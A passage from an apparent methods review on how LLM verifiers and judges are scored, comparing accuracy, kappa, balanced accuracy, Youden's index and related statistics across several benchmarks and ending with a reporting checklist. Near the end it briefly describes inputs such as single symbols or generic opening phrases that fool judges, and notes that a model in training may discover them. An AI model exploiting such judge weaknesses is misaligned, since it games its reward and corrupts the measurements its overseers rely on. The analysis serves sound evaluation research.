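| Precision | 69% | 93% | 32% | 72% |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
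| Matthews correlation | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.90 | 0.745 |
| Youden's index | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| AUROC (as binary verifiers) | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.90 | 0.745 |

The last three rows depend only on T and F, so they do not change. The other five statistics depend on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. A's accuracy stays at 90% only because A makes both kinds of error at the same rate.

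Accuracy, F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation all rank A higher when 20% of answers are correct and B higher when 5% are. Two teams could therefore measure the same T and F for these verifiers and still recommend different ones, just because their test sets had different shares of correct answers. Accuracy can also favor a verifier that rejects everything. On the weaker generator, such a verifier would be 95% accurate, which is more accurate than A, just as always predicting "no tornado" was more accurate than Finley's forecasts.

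In our notation, kappa is

2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − s) + s(1 − π)].

Kappa equals J when half the outputs are correct, and for any F above zero it shrinks towards zero as correct outputs become rare. For a generator that is right 1% of the time, A's kappa is only 0.14. A verifier that accepted 16% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones would have the same kappa, although its J would be 0.15, compared with 0.80 for A.

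This makes a low kappa hard to interpret. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts mostly matched but whose chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative, and concludes that raw agreement overstates consistency. Collot and colleagues object that the correction for chance can push the score towards zero even when a classifier handles the rare class well. Both explanations for a low kappa occur in practice, and we need T and F to tell which one applies.

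A statistic that changes with the mix can still be useful. A's precision falls from 69% to 32% because the answers it accepts from the weaker generator are less reliable. But the published figure can mislead a reader who applies it to a different generator. T, F and the base accuracy determine every number in the table, but a reader can't recover T and F from any single row.

### The case for balanced accuracy

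Collot and colleagues want one number for choosing a judge that will compare models by how often they pass a task or break a policy. They require that the number not depend on the share of positive labels in the test data, that it mean the same thing if someone swaps the names "positive" and "negative", and that it count performance on both classes.

J meets all three and is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the true difference between two models. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order. Collot and colleagues recommend publishing balanced accuracy because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1. They prefer it to reporting T and specificity as a pair, since one judge may have the higher T and another the higher specificity.

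The researchers tested the recommendation in 100,000 simulated cases, each with three judges and five models. Each judge's T and F were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each model showed the behaviour between 1% and 50% of the time. Every judge marked 200 outputs from each model, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. The researchers then gave the judges a separate set of 800 labelled outputs and checked how often choosing a judge by each statistic gave the best one.

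| Statistic used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

When positives were rare in the labelled set, balanced accuracy was also the most robust of the four statistics, while the loss from choosing a verifier by accuracy more than doubled. Adding labels beyond the first one or two thousand made little difference to any of the four.

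This is reasonable evidence against choosing judges by accuracy or F1, but the simulated judges are unlike real candidates. Drawing T and F independently between 0 and 1 makes half the judges worse than chance, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding judges that no developer would consider. The choice of "best" judge also depended partly on luck, because the researchers identified it from a single noisy trial. The paper is also inconsistent about sample sizes. Its appendix gives 2,000 outputs per model and 2,000 labels for the same results.

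### Adding sampling noise

The paper's second worked example shows what J leaves out. Two judges, which we call loose and strict, marked 1,000 outputs, of which 200 were positive. The last row is not in the paper but follows from its counts, with σ = √(s(1 − s)) as before.

| | Loose judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 25% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 0% |
| Youden's index | 0.225 | 0.20 |
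| Precision | 71% | 100% |
| J/σ | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The strict judge is better for selecting answers, although Collot and colleagues conclude that the loose judge is better because its J is higher. If "positive" meant "correct", every answer the strict judge accepted in this sample would be right, compared with 71% for the loose judge, but the strict judge would need 25 draws per accepted answer instead of 14.

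The strict judge is also better for the paper's intended task, comparing two models. Suppose one model shows the behaviour 20% of the time and another 30%, and each judge marks 1,000 outputs from each model. The loose judge measures rates of 7% and 9.25%, a gap of 2.25 points. The strict judge measures 4% and 6%, a gap of 2 points. But the strict judge's rates are less noisy because they are closer to zero, so its gap is 2.05 standard errors, compared with 1.84 for the loose judge.

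For small differences between models, the strength of the signal is proportional to J/σ. At 20% prevalence, the loose judge would need about a third more outputs to match the strict one. In the paper's other example, the two judges of policy violations described at the start have J values of 0.61 and 0.49. Their J/σ values, again calculated from the paper's counts, are almost the same, at 1.55 and 1.53.

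Multiplying J/σ by √(π(1 − π)) gives the Matthews correlation. That factor is the same for every judge tested on the same outputs, so the Matthews correlation ranks judges by how well they detect small differences around prevalence π. Both the correlation and the noise change with the mix of outputs, which is why the correlation ranks judge A higher at 20% prevalence and judge B higher at 5%. The simulation did not include the Matthews correlation among its four statistics.

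The data also give little evidence about which of the two judges has the higher J, because the gap between them is 0.025 and each J has a standard error of about 0.03. Readers can't see this uncertainty in a table that gives only point estimates.

Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and advise developers to look at the underlying counts as well. Their requirement that the two classes be interchangeable does not suit a verifier that selects answers, because users see the wrong answers it accepts but not the correct ones it rejects.

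### What verifier benchmarks publish

Two benchmarks share the name VerifyBench, and neither reports F. Both test verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report only accuracy in *VerifyBench*. They discarded surplus examples to get a main test set of 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 95.8%. With balanced classes this implies a J of 0.916, but F could be anything from 0% to 8.4%. The share of correct answers among those it accepts from our generator could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

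Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from answers on which five strong models had split three to two. It has 291 correct answers and 709 wrong ones. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 72.6%, but a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Without T and F, we can't tell whether GPT-4o was telling correct answers from wrong ones or just rejecting most answers.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives verifiers' accuracy and T on answers by one generator, QwQ-32B, to 3,989 science and maths questions. About 45% of the answers are correct, so we can work out F. The verifier Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 91.1% and a T of 93.7%, which implies an F of about 11%.

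The calculation gives no single answer for xVerify-9B-C, a specialised verifier, because its T values appear to be swapped with a smaller model's in one of two tables in the paper. Depending on which table is right, its F is about 4% or 7%, and its precision on our generator is 84% or 75%. Publishing the counts would have made the mistake easy to find.

A third benchmark does report both rates. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked 19 models to write verifiers. Each model received a task and its environment and wrote a program to judge solutions, which the researchers ran on hidden test cases. There were 4,993 cases across 222 tasks involving tool use, software environments and code. The main score is J multiplied by 100, averaged over tasks. These are the top five models, with the likelihood ratio calculated from the published rates:

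| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions not rejected | Youden's index | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 5.4% | 0.62 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 13.7% | 0.54 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 16.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 4.0% | 0.53 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 3.7% | 0.53 | 15 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-sol have almost the same J, but at these rates, 51% of the answers accepted from our generator would be correct with Kimi K3's verifiers and 78% with GPT-5.6-sol's. The true ratios may be somewhat higher, because the third column includes cases where a verifier crashed or gave no verdict.

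The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a separate batch of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 rejected every solution they were given, and these caused more than 93% of the false rejections. On most of the other tasks, the verifiers accepted nearly every valid solution. A developer could offset a T of 67% by drawing more candidates if each verifier missed about a third of valid solutions, but extra candidates don't help on a task whose verifier rejects everything.

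Yin and colleagues did not repeat the runs or test the differences for significance, so the order of models with similar scores means little. Changing the software that runs a model can change its score by more than most of the gaps between models in the table. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54 to 66 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol's fell from 53 to 26 in Codex.

### What other papers publish

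Many papers report agreement with human labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes write in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) that people usually validate judges by the share of verdicts that match exactly, and that this overstates how well a judge discriminates. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses kappa, and the judges that met its standard for human-like marking scored between 0.78 and 0.82. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, compares three judges by macro-F1, averaged over 12 reports. All of these figures depend on the mix of labels.

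Papers on selecting answers tend to use AUROC. Kim and colleagues, whose verifier evaluates all the candidates together, report AUROC, three measures of how well scores match probabilities, and best-of-N accuracy, but not T and F at any threshold. Their results on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, include a case in which AUROC and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Adding up a small verifier's scores for candidates that gave the same answer, then rescaling the totals within each question, lowered the AUROC of this verifier, called Probe, from 0.884 to 0.825 but raised best-of-4 accuracy slightly, from 28.9% to 29.1%. The rescaling probably removed information about which questions were easy, which had inflated the pooled AUROC.

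Kim and colleagues give the spread over five training runs, which covers only the randomness of training. It does not include the uncertainty from testing on 448 questions, which could be up to about two percentage points here. *UniScale* has a similar problem. It reports a very small p-value for the correlation of 0.51 between scores and correctness, although its samples come from only 210 questions, each answered 504 times.

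Even papers that give both error rates may define them the other way round. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that look for invented citations, so a "positive" is a bad citation. Its false-positive rate is the share of genuine citations flagged, which is a false-negative rate in our terms. The paper also shows how much F depends on the source of the wrong items. The three models tested missed 27–34% of fake citations written by a language model, but at most 8% of those designed to be deceptive.

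The opposite can happen when the wrong answers target a judge's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes tests in which single symbols or generic opening phrases raised the average F to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 15% for GPT-4o. An F measured on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to F on such inputs, and a model in training may discover them.

### A short reporting list

A paper that introduces or relies on a verifier should report the following:

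- T and F separately, with counts and intervals. For verifier B on the calibration set of 500 outputs used earlier, that would be T = 50% (50 of 100, interval 40–60%) and F = 1.0% (4 of 400, interval 0.3–2.5%). Readers can then calculate J, or the precision for their own generator, and see how uncertain it is.
- The generator and the question set. If the researchers constructed the wrong answers or chose them to be deceptive, they should give F separately for each kind.
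- The base accuracy of the outputs, and whether anyone balanced the classes. Without it, readers cannot interpret accuracy, precision, F1 or kappa, or work back from them to T and F.
- The threshold, how the researchers set it and on which data. A threshold chosen for the highest J on the test data makes the verifier look better than it is.
- For a verifier with scores, the part of the ROC curve where F is low, such as T at an F of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The slope there limits accuracy when a program draws many candidates. The number of wrong outputs matters too, because 400 of them cannot show what happens at an F of 0.1%.
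- The variation between questions. At a minimum, this means the number of questions, the answers per question, and the share of questions on which the verifier rejected every correct answer. Any AUROC should come with a version calculated within questions.
- How the labels were made, and what happened when the verifier gave no verdict. Yin and colleagues had to discard 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the source benchmarks. In 35 of those, the software counted skipped tests as passes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that the three common ways of handling abstentions answer different questions, so a paper should state which one it used and what share of outputs received a verdict.
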